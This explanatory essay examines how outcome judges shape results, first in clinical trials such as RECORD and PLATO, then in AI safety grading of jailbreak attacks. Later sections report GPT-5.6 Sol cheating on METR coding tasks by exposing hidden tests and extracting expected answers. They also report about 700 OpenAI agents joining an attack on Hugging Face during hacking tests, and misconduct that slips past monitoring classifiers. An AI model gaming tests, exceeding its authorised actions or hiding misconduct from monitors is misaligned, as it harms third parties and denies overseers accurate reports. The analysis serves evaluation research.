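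A trial team can lower that threshold by searching for cases itself. *Comparison of Investigator Reported and Clinical Event Committee–Adjudicated Outcome Events in GLASSY* (2021) describes a project within a large open-label heart trial that had relied on investigators' reports. The project's committee reviewed potential events that the sites had not reported, as well as those they had. Such a search still misses events that nobody recorded, such as pain that a patient never mentioned or a doctor never wrote down.

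### How a case file can steer a blinded committee

The site's bias can still affect cases that do reach the committee. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* warns that an account written by someone who knows the treatment can mislead a blinded committee.

The heart-attack rubric from the ADVANCE trial, which required two findings out of three, shows how this could happen. A patient might have raised blood markers and an unclear heart tracing. The verdict then depends on whether typical symptoms lasted at least 15 minutes, and the only evidence may be a paragraph by the treating doctor. The committee confirms a heart attack if the doctor writes "chest pain for about 20 minutes", but probably doesn't if the doctor writes "some discomfort, soon settled". A doctor who believes in the drug could choose the second wording without intending to deceive,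 and the committee would apply its rubric correctly to a slanted account.

The file can also reveal the treatment, as in the Danish heart-attack trial. Even with a drug's name blacked out, the notes may describe its side effects or a change of dose that makes sense for only one of the drugs.

Sometimes it is better to define the outcome so that it depends less on written accounts. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* describes TRIGGER, a trial of blood transfusion policies for patients bleeding from the stomach or upper gut. Each hospital followed one policy, so all its staff knew the treatment. Photographs of the bleeding weren't always available, especially at night, so a committee would often have had to rely on an unblinded clinician's notes. The team decided that this defeated the purpose of a committee and changed the definition of the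 outcome instead. Vomiting blood no longer counted by itself, and someone had to see active bleeding during an internal examination, surgery or a scan. This meant the trial might miss a few bleeds in patients too ill for a procedure.

In TAPPS, a trial of treatments for fluid around the lungs, the outcome was whether a patient had a further drainage procedure. The unblinded clinician could decide alone to order one if an X-ray showed fluid filling more than a third of the space around the lung. Below that level, where there was most room for opinion, the clinician had to agree the decision with a blinded colleague. The chief investigator, also blinded, settled disagreements.

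Case files can be incomplete as well as slanted. In *Minimising source data queries to streamline endpoint adjudication*, Tolmie, Dinnett and colleagues (2011) logged the problems in 1,595 case files from a double-blind trial at 280 centres in 25 countries. Of the 782 queries their unit raised, 117 involved missing heart tracings, 83 missing blood-marker results and 131 other missing results or reports. The committee asked for more clinical information 50 times and postponed its decision 39 times. Tolmie and colleagues say that the delays had no effect on the trial's results. But these gaps remained after the sponsor had made several checks, and the team did not log problems that staff fixed within one working day.

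The form of the evidence may matter too. In REVASCAT, another stroke trial covered by *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, adjudicators agreed with site investigators on the patient's level of disability 63% of the time when using telephone recordings and 87% of the time when using video. Readers couldn't tell which method was used from a statement that "blinded experts assessed disability".

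### Rosiglitazone: one trial, two committees

The RECORD trial is a rare case in which a second committee judged a whole trial again. It tested the heart safety of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug made by GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), in about 4,450 patients between 2001 and 2008. Patients took either rosiglitazone with one older drug (metformin or a sulfonylurea) or both older drugs together. Doctors and patients knew which drugs each patient was taking.

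RECORD found no excess of its main outcome, death or hospital admission from cardiovascular causes, but it could not rule out an excess of heart attacks, which a pooled analysis of shorter trials had suggested in 2007. When advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the drug in 2010, they noted that RECORD had counted few events, possibly because it had missed or mishandled some. The FDA then required GSK to commission a new evaluation of the trial's deaths, heart attacks and strokes. GSK paid the Duke Clinical Research Institute, an academic research centre, to carry it out.

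The original committee had seven members. A contractor removed treatment details from the files, and two physicians judged each case independently. They reviewed only deaths and hospital admissions, which the sites were supposed to report. Duke used a new panel, and the appendix to its results lists 22 physicians, none of whom worked for GSK or had served on the original committee.

Duke also changed how cases reached the judges. Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues (2013), in *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*, explain that a computer program searched the trial's database for signs of an event, while coordinators read the paper documents by hand. The program flagged 2,052 possible heart attacks and the coordinators another 49, many of them duplicates. GSK blacked out the names of the study drugs and other diabetes drugs before handing over the data,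 and Duke staff checked the files again. (Some clues may have survived. Lopes and colleagues note that rosiglitazone increased fractures in women and admissions for heart failure, and a reviewer who knew this could at least have guessed.)

New information was hard to get so long after the trial. Duke sent the sites 197 requests. The sites did not answer 74 of them and said they had nothing more for another 81. The other 42 brought in extra data, which changed nine verdicts. Both panels therefore worked largely from the same records.

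Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues (2013) compared the two panels' findings in *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*. A hazard ratio above 1 means more events on rosiglitazone.

| Outcome | Original committee: patients | Original committee: hazard ratio | Duke: patients | Duke: hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular or unexplained death, heart attack or stroke | 319 | 0.93 (0.74 to 1.15) | 369 | 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17) |
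| Cardiovascular or unexplained death | 131 | 0.84 (0.59 to 1.18) | 184 | 0.90 (0.68 to 1.21) |
| Heart attack | 120 | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) | 128 | 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59) |
| Stroke | 109 | 0.72 (0.49 to 1.06) | 113 | 0.79 (0.54 to 1.14) |

The comparison between the drugs hardly changed, but many individual verdicts did. The panels judged 251 of the same deaths and disagreed about the cause of 52 (21%). Duke counted 40% more cardiovascular or unexplained deaths. Much of the difference came from patients with cancer who died long after their last medical record. The original committee tended to attribute these deaths to the cancer, whereas Duke tended to call the cause unknown, and the trial's rules counted unknown causes as cardiovascular. Neither panel was clearly wrong, since the cause of death often wasn't in the files. Duke's physicians thought they had enough information to judge 94.3%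 of the strokes and 78.1% of the heart attacks, but only 45.5% of the deaths.

RECORD's investigators replied to their critics partly by joining the re-evaluation. The original trial's principal investigator and its committee chair commented on Duke's draft protocol, and members of the steering committee wrote up the results with Duke. Mahaffey and colleagues conclude that the new verdicts support the original findings and show no systematic bias in how the first team handled the reports it received. They also concede that nobody knows how many events the sites failed to report, and that blinding the panel could not remove other biases from an open-label trial.

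This answers the complaint about mishandled events much better than the complaint about events that never entered the database. Some critics had calculated a hazard ratio of 1.42 for heart attacks from the sites' own reports, well above the first committee's 1.14, and suspected that the committee's rulings had masked a real danger. Duke's figure of 1.13 suggests that a second blinded panel would also have lowered the ratio. Neither panel's result shows that the drug is safe, because both confidence intervals allow for an increase in heart attacks of about 60%.

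The papers describe GSK's role and disclose that Mahaffey had received grants and consulting fees from the company, so a reader can weigh the Duke panel's independence. The findings were released with little publicity. A blog post from NEJM (2013), a leading medical journal, noted that the re-evaluation was on GSK's website and reported the company's explanation that it does not usually publicise data it places there.

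### Ticagrelor: heart attacks the sites did not count

The PLATO trial compared two drugs that prevent blood clots, ticagrelor and clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients with a heart attack or unstable angina (chest pain that is a warning sign of one). The committee counted more heart attacks than the sites did, and most of the extra ones were in one treatment group.

| Heart attacks | Ticagrelor | Clopidogrel | Difference |
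|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by the sites | 580 | 618 | 38 |
| Counted by the committee | 610 | 689 | 79 |
| Counted by the committee and included in the trial's main outcome | 504 | 593 | 89 |

The committee counted a net 30 more heart attacks on ticagrelor than the sites had reported, and 71 more on clopidogrel, which doubled ticagrelor's apparent advantage in the raw count. *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results* (2025) argues that adjudication was late and inflated ticagrelor's benefit, and that this led to the drug's approval. It calls on regulators to consider independent audits when they suspect that people in a trial have learned who received which drug.

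The trial's procedures suggest a more innocent explanation. The committee reviewed suspected heart attacks that showed up in blood markers as well as those the sites reported, so it could find events the sites had overlooked. Many of these patients had just had a heart attack, and a second one is presumably easy to miss when the blood markers are already high. The committee used criteria set in advance, and the protocol excluded "silent" heart attacks, which cause no noticeable symptoms, from the comparison between treatments.

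PLATO's investigators responded by publishing both counts. They maintain that the site reports and the committee's verdicts gave similar results, although the reduction in heart attacks reached statistical significance with the committee's verdicts and narrowly missed it with the site reports. The change in the estimated effect was modest, but it crossed the threshold many readers use to decide whether to believe a result.

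The totals aren't enough to settle the dispute, because a net increase of 71 could mean 71 additions, or 150 additions and 79 removals. If ticagrelor works, we would expect some imbalance in newly found heart attacks, but 30 against 71 is far more lopsided than the sites' 580 against 618. It would help to know how many events the committee added and removed in each group, and whether it learned of each one from a site report or a blood marker. An imbalance in the cases that people chose to send would be more worrying than one in events flagged automatically by a blood marker, because the latter would be hard to blame on a biased clinician. Still, suspicion alone isn't evidence that anyone knew which treatment patients received, and a committee that searches more widely than the sites should find more events.

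### Do small average differences make the judge unimportant?

It is reasonable to argue for using fewer committees, because they rarely change a trial's conclusion and are expensive. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* puts the average cost at about £2,300 for each verdict a committee changed, and the total cost at more than £100,000 in two of the nine trials with cost estimates. It suggests that adjudication matters less when the site investigators are blinded. The paper's team acknowledges that it produced half of the 12 studies behind that advice, but the other studies broadly agree. RECORD also supports using fewer committees, since a complete second round of judging barely changed the comparison.

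However, the evidence comes from a selected group of trials. Comparing two judges requires both sets of verdicts, and the review of stroke trials obtained them for only 15 of the 89 trials that might have qualified. Ndounga Diakou and colleagues had to exclude 11 trials because their data were incomplete. The 15 stroke trials were mostly of high quality and measured fairly objective outcomes, so they may have needed their committees less than other trials do.

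Two panels of judges can also reach similar comparisons between treatments while counting different numbers of events. The two RECORD panels produced similar hazard ratios, but one attributed 53 more deaths to cardiovascular or unknown causes than the other. Such differences matter when weighing the strokes a drug prevents against the serious bleeds it causes, because both numbers depend on which events the judges counted. They matter even more when the result is a single rate with no comparison group.

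A trial team that decides against paying for a committee still needs to say who judged the outcomes. Without a committee, the site investigators become the judges, and the case for trusting them is that they were blinded and that the outcome left them little room for opinion. Readers can check neither condition unless the team reports it, and half of the teams in the open trials reviewed by Kahan, Rehal and Cro gave no information about blinding. Reporting where the cases came from matters just as much. The team in the invented trial could truthfully report that a blinded committee had confirmed all 146 heart attacks, and readers would have no reason to doubt the relative risk of 0.62 unless the team also reported that the committee had seen only the events that unblinded doctors chose to send.

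## How much does an AI safety result depend on the grader?

A different grader can more than double an AI safety rate even when the model's answers stay the same. Changing who judged the outcomes rarely altered a clinical trial's conclusion, but an AI safety rate usually has no comparison group that could cancel out the grader's errors.

### How an auto-grader and a human panel reach a verdict

Auto-graders range from simple word searches to chatbots working from detailed instructions. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight auto-graders from published research on the same answers. The crudest grader searches each answer for 37 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counts the answer as harmful if it finds none. The list includes "is not", so a bomb recipe containing that phrase would count as a refusal.

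Three of the eight are safety classifiers, models trained to sort text into safe and unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3 receives the user's request along with the answer, whereas OpenAI's Moderation service receives the answer alone. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, reads only the first 1,500 characters of an answer.

The other four use GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, with different instructions. To grade an answer, a program pastes it into a fixed prompt, usually with the request that produced it. The model writes a verdict, which may be a score or a yes or no, and the program extracts it. A cutoff converts scores into "harmful" or "not harmful". The program then divides the number of answers marked harmful by the total. One of the four prompts is a simple instruction to rate harmfulness from 1 to 5. Another includes rules, such as that vague or very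 short answers don't count.

Human graders go through similar steps but need more preparation. In Wan and colleagues' paper, the first author practised on 520 other answers, wrote a rubric from this experience, and finalised it before grading. For each case she saw the request, the full answer and the rubric, but not the auto-graders' verdicts. For requests about weapons or hacking, she counted an answer as harmful if it gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't quite work. Fake news had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes didn't count. When one model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for sauce, she marked the answer as harmless.

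With a panel, someone also has to check that its members apply the rubric consistently. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how well auto-graders match human verdicts, hired graders had to pass a quiz of ten answers that the research team had already marked. They scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more meant harmful. The team then reviewed 90 of their verdicts and agreed with 95%. The standard behind a human verdict also varies between studies. This panel judged whether the model was willing to comply, whatever the subject, so it might have marked as harmful some answers that Wan and colleagues excused.

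### Why "over 90% agreement" is too little to disclose

Suppose a human panel reads 200 responses and finds 20 of them harmful. An auto-grader marks the same 200. It catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 9 others.

| | Auto-grader: harmful | Auto-grader: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel: harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Panel: not harmful | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

The auto-grader reports 25 ÷ 200 = 12.5% harmful, where the panel reports 10%. They agree on 16 + 171 = 187 responses, or 93.5%. To get Cohen's kappa, we need the agreement that chance alone would produce if each side kept its own rate of flagging:

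both say harmful: 0.125 × 0.10 = 0.0125

both say not harmful: 0.875 × 0.90 = 0.7875

chance agreement: 0.0125 + 0.7875 = 0.80

κ = (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.675, or about 0.68

The auto-grader missed 4 of the 20 harmful responses, and 9 of its 25 flags (36%) were wrong, even though many researchers would call 0.68 respectable.

A developer could truthfully say that this auto-grader has "over 90% agreement with human experts", but a program that called every response harmless would agree with the panel on 180 of 200 (90%) without detecting any harm. The agreement figure also doesn't show whether the errors were missed harms or false alarms. The 13 disagreements here would give 93.5% agreement either way, but the reported rate would be 3.5% if all 13 were missed harms and 16.5% if all 13 were false alarms.

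Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the share of responses that are harmful. If only 20 of 1,000 responses are harmful, the same auto-grader, which catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, catches 16 and wrongly flags 49. Agreement rises slightly, to 94.7%, but kappa falls to 0.36. Three-quarters of the flags are wrong, and the reported rate of harmful responses is 6.5% when the true rate is 2%. A developer who tests a grader on a sample with many harmful responses and then uses it where harm is rare could badly overstate the danger while quoting a high agreement figure.

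Publishing the four counts in the table would solve much of this, because a reader could then work back to the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the rarer mix, the formula gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is the correct rate. It also turns the original 12.5% back into 10%. The formula works only if the error rates stay the same from one set of answers to the next, and they often don't.

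### The same answers under different graders

Wan and colleagues tested graders on a real mix of this kind. They put 520 harmful requests to each of two older open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They added a string of odd characters, found by an automated search, to each request to get past the model's refusals. The human grader judged 48 of the 1,040 answers harmful. The rates and percentages below are calculated from the published error counts, with both models combined.

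| Grader | Reported rate | Agreement with human | Kappa | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.6% | – | – | – |
| Word search | 6.5% | 96.7% | 0.69 | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.3% | 97.8% | 0.79 | 31% |
| HarmBench classifier | 3.2% | 97.4% | 0.65 | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 92.3% | 0.21 | 78% |
| GPT-4o, score, no criteria | 4.6% | 96.9% | 0.65 | 33% |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, no criteria | 4.8% | 97.9% | 0.76 | 24% |
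| GPT-4o, score, with criteria | 6.3% | 97.0% | 0.71 | 37% |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, with criteria | 4.5% | 98.4% | 0.81 | 17% |

Every grader has "over 90% agreement" with the human, including OpenAI Moderation, which got 45 of its 58 flags wrong. A program that flagged nothing would have had higher agreement than OpenAI Moderation, at 95.4%. GPT-4o, when prompted for a score without criteria, flagged the same share of answers as the human, but it missed 16 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 16 others, so a correct overall rate doesn't prove that the individual verdicts are right.

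The choice of grader also affects which model looks safer. The human grader found little difference between Llama-2 (4.2% harmful) and Llama-3 (5.0%). Llama-3 looks safer than Llama-2 under the HarmBench classifier (1.9% against 4.4%) but more dangerous under OpenAI Moderation (7.7% against 3.5%). Only the OpenAI Moderation gap is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Grading errors on Llama-3's answers explain both gaps. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 harmful answers, 14 of which were misinformation such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 harmless answers, at least 32 of which appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. It seems to have reacted to the mention of a bomb.

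Some disagreements between graders are about what counts as harm. Llama-3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story in which pirates demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the best-performing GPT-4o prompt treated it as parody. It's hard to call either verdict wrong without first deciding what the test should count as harm. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on attacks of this kind and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only 5 developed their own.

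Newer models also disagree as graders. *MUSE* (2026), which presents a platform for safety tests, compared two OpenAI models as graders by giving GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the same instructions and the same 190 turns of conversation. They agreed on 83.7% of turns. GPT-4o recorded full compliance with the harmful request in 23 turns (12.1%) and GPT-5.2 in 9 (4.7%), all of which GPT-4o had also counted. *MUSE* chose GPT-5.2 because it was stricter about what counts as a successful attack. The comparison includes no human verdicts, so it doesn't show which grader is more accurate.

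*A Coin Flip for Safety* claims that auto-graders perform little better than chance when judging models' answers to attacks. The claim is based on 6,642 human verdicts on answers from four open models. Four auto-graders judged a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives their average accuracy as 53% in one place and 57% in another.

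That result needs a caveat about the cases. The human graders saw only answers that another auto-grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so most of the obvious refusals had dropped out. Auto-graders find those easy. In Wan and colleagues' test, all eight rejected 918 of the 1,040 answers. "A coin flip" therefore describes performance on difficult answers and would be far too harsh for an ordinary mix. But the flagged answers are the ones that make up a reported rate of harm, and the humans called only 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful, about 22%. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, as 78% harmful, which its own counts contradict.)

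False alarms especially distort results when a tester tries many times and counts one flag as success. The Best-of-N attack, for example, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, with small random changes to the wording. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the chance of at least one false flag after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N was the most successful attack by the auto-grader's count and the least successful after correction for false alarms.

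*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that chatbots used as graders recognised refusals well but overrated the harm in empty replies that sound compliant, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found auto-graders more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. Different graders often disagreed about the same output, and language and writing style could affect their verdicts.

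The grader's influence on a result has limits. Wan and colleagues also tried an attack that alters a model's internal workings to disable refusals. It was far more successful than the strings of odd characters under all eight graders, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. Changing the grader wouldn't reverse a difference that large, but it could probably reverse a three-point difference between two models.

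### When the scoring rule decides the result

The same verdicts can produce different results depending on which scores count as harmful. Wan and colleagues recalculated the rate from the same set of GPT-4o scores on the 1-to-5 scale. It was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as harmful and 1.3% when only a 5 counted, as in some published work.

The choice made a much bigger difference in June 2026, when METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a set of over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. Longer tasks are usually harder, so a model that succeeds on more of them gets a longer horizon.

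GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's interim submissions contained code to expose the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

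| How METR counts a run with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (run discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The longest estimate is at least 24 times the shortest, even though the model did the same things in all three. Discarding the runs also affected the result, because it left METR with no data on several especially informative long tasks. That is why the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

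Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the task as instructed, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it avoided. The choice also affects comparisons between models. According to Transformer, GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A figure of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both, unless their figures rose as much under the same rule.

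METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Because METR published all three estimates and defined cheating, readers can see how unreliable the usual figure of 11.3 hours is. That figure also depends on how much of the cheating METR detected.

### Do models still favour their own family?

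A grader might also favour some models over others. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models tended to prefer their own answers, longer answers, and answers in a particular position. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng then linked this self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. Their result became a standard reason for not letting a model grade related models.

One weakness of the early comparisons is that a model may give its own answers higher marks because they are better, rather than because it favors them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes how later researchers tried to separate the two explanations, for example by using tasks with checkable answers.

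After allowing for answer quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, two weaker Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers too harshly. The effect could be about as large as a 0.02 gap in score between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which is small but enough to reverse a close ranking. *UDA* (2025) found an even wider spread on one set of questions, where models rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other graders did. Because that comparison treats the other graders as the standard, some of the spread may be legitimate disagreement.

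Most of this research concerns how good or helpful an answer is. There is less evidence on safety verdicts, but it is more reassuring. *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety test, compared the failure rates that individual graders gave to models from their own family and to other models, and found no strong pattern of leniency toward their own family. A bigger problem was one grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave less stable results than the others when used alone and agreed least with human annotators.

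Family preference is still a concern in 2026. *Who Judges Matters* cites new work that finds it even when graders follow a written rubric, and other work in which graders favour models that behave like them, whoever developed those models. But it's no longer reasonable to assume that every model favours its own family, or that the bias has a known size. The early findings came from models that are now several generations old, and the bias differs in size and even direction between models, so results for one grader are a poor guide to another. Using a different company's model as the grader is a sensible precaution, though that model can still be lenient, erratic or wrong for other reasons.

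### Claude as a judge of Claude's work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index goes further than having a model grade answers from related models. Anthropic's own models rated how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs, as the company acknowledges. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February.

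Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without humans. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which counts as leading, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages.

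The share of work rated AL4 or above, 26%, depends heavily on where the grader draws the line between AL3 and AL4. Over 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, so about two-thirds was rated AL3. If the grader mistakenly rated a quarter of the true AL3 work as AL4, the correct share would be about 4%. If the grader instead rated some AL4 work as AL3, 26% could be an underestimate.

The rise since February is harder to attribute to grader error. If Claude always rated a fixed share of human-led work as AI-led, that share couldn't be much above 1%, or the February figure would have been higher. A constant error that small could not produce a jump to 26%. This assumes that the same grader rated both months in the same way. Borderline cases between AL3 and AL4 were also probably rarer in February, so the grader would have had fewer chances to make this mistake.

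Disclosing that Claude was the grader helps readers know which bias to look for. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic itself lists the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work as a risk of such measurements. To estimate how often Claude graded incorrectly, readers would also need human ratings for a sample of the same records.

METR has since examined a related question from inside Anthropic. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI. This estimate supports the general direction of the index but is not a check of its ratings. METR also warned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or language model can grade.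 Work that can't be graded automatically may be progressing more slowly, and would be easy to leave out of a measurement.

A judge with access to a company's internal evidence can also interpret it differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

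### HealthBench: a panel and an auto-grader that outsiders can check

OpenAI disclosed far more about the grading of HealthBench, a test of medical answers that it published in 2025. It worked with 262 physicians and used its model GPT-4.1 as the auto-grader. For each case, the grader gets a conversation, a model's response and one criterion, and decides whether the response meets it. OpenAI published how well the auto-grader matched the physicians and how well the physicians matched one another. It also published 60,896 individual physician verdicts, with anonymous codes for the physicians.

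On its main measure, macro F1, the auto-grader scored 0.709. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

The auto-grader in the worked example has an F1 of 32 / (32 + 9 + 4) = 0.71 for "harmful" and 0.96 for "not harmful". Their average, the macro F1, is 0.84. GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 is well below that, which on its own might look like a reason to reject the auto-grader.

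HealthBench found that pairs of physicians agreed between 55% and 75% of the time, as did physicians and the model. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases from the physician verdicts OpenAI released, most with two physicians each, and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5%. Since they judged 77% of criteria met, two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance alone. The kappa between physicians is therefore roughly estimated at a little under 0.4, well below the auto-grader's 0.68 in the worked example.

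Borgohain and Mariathas then broke down the variation in verdicts by source. Differences between individual physicians, such as one being generally stricter than another, accounted for only 2.4%, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the rate of disagreement. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on those in between.

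Readers would learn less from knowing exactly which physicians were on this panel than from seeing the criteria and the cases. That may not hold for a panel whose members have more varied training or a stake in the result. Missing context and ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference, so some of the disagreement may come from what the graders were given to read.

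### The case for auto-graders

Low agreement among experts is one of the best arguments for using auto-graders, because it means that human grading is less reliable than it sounds. Borgohain and Mariathas cite similar results from elsewhere in medicine. Pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed on 75.3% of them, but on only 48% of a borderline type. In trials of the standard criteria for psychiatric diagnosis, the kappa for major depression was 0.28. In another study they cite, a panel of language models agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another (0.47 against 0.43, where 1 is perfect). It would be unfair to require an auto-grader to agree with a human expert more closely than a second expert would.

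Scale is another argument for auto-graders, because the realistic alternative for very large tasks is usually to check a tiny sample or nothing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested attacks with 100 requests on four models. At up to 10,000 attempts per request, Best-of-N alone could produce 4 million answers, while humans graded 6,642 across all the attacks. Monitoring a model in use requires even more grading. Anthropic's automated system checked more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026, according to Mint. At ten seconds per decision, one person would need about 1,400 years of full-time work to check that many.

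Auto-graders can also be more consistent than people, who get tired or become stricter after reading something shocking. A fixed version of a model with fixed instructions and little randomness should give nearly the same verdict each time, and another team can rerun it to check. This advantage disappears if the developer updates the model without notice, and CAREBench's use of Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that stability can't be assumed.

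A consistent auto-grader also repeats its mistakes. If it mistakes refusals about bombs for harmful answers, it will do so every time, whereas physicians' individual quirks tend to average out over a large panel. Using several auto-graders helps only if their mistakes differ. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the auto-graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously about the answers to a request but contradicted the human verdicts.

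A compromise that takes less work is to have people check only the responses that the auto-grader flags. In the worked example, a panel would read 25 responses instead of 200 and strike out the 9 false alarms. The reported rate would then fall from 12.5% to 8%, below the true 10%, because the panel would not see the 4 harmful responses that the auto-grader missed.

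## How do the cases and records supplied to graders shape an AI finding?

A panel that reads only the responses an auto-grader has flagged can't find the ones the auto-grader missed. Every other way of choosing cases also leaves something out, and so does every kind of case file. An investigation in August 2026 illustrates both problems well, because the investigators described their records in detail and received much better ones partway through.

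In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are models that can run commands on a computer without a person approving each step. During the testing, roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents findings from OpenAI's records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an AI safety organisation, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another.

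### How cases reach the grader

Grading every item in a test avoids selecting among the results, but it hides faults in the test itself. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. If those tasks are impossible, a flawless model would score 78%, and a reader would blame the missing 22% on the model.

A random sample takes less work to grade than the full set but can miss rare behaviour. If 1 in 100 transcripts (records of single runs) contains an attempt to deceive someone, a random sample of 30 will contain no such attempt about 74% of the time. A sample that isn't random can also bias the result, as happened when METR discarded the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

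Developers often use a classifier to search very large collections of transcripts and pick out suspicious ones for people to read. The cases it misses are unlikely to be random, since a classifier is best at finding the kinds of misconduct its makers had in mind. A model that hides its misconduct may not trigger the classifier at all. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and had found several new weaknesses.

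The developer can also choose the examples by hand. These can prove that something happened, but they don't show how often. They leave out whatever the developer overlooked or chose not to share, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

### Estimating what a classifier missed

A developer can estimate the number of missed cases by checking a sample of the transcripts that the classifier did not flag. Suppose the classifier flags 500 of 100,000 transcripts, and a panel reads those 500 and confirms misconduct in 300. The panel then reads a random 1,000 of the other 99,500 and finds 2 more cases.

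missed cases ≈ (2 / 1,000) × 99,500 = 199

total cases ≈ 300 + 199 = 499

The best estimate therefore rises from 300 cases to about 500. Each transcript in the sample represents about 100 in the unflagged pile, so two transcripts add almost 200 cases.

An estimate based on finding two cases is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the number of missed cases runs from about 24 to 717. A random sample of 1,000 would contain two or more missed cases only 2.5% of the time if there were 24 in all, and two or fewer only 2.5% of the time if there were 717. The total number of cases could therefore be anywhere from about 324 to 1,017, so the classifier caught between 29% and 93% of them.

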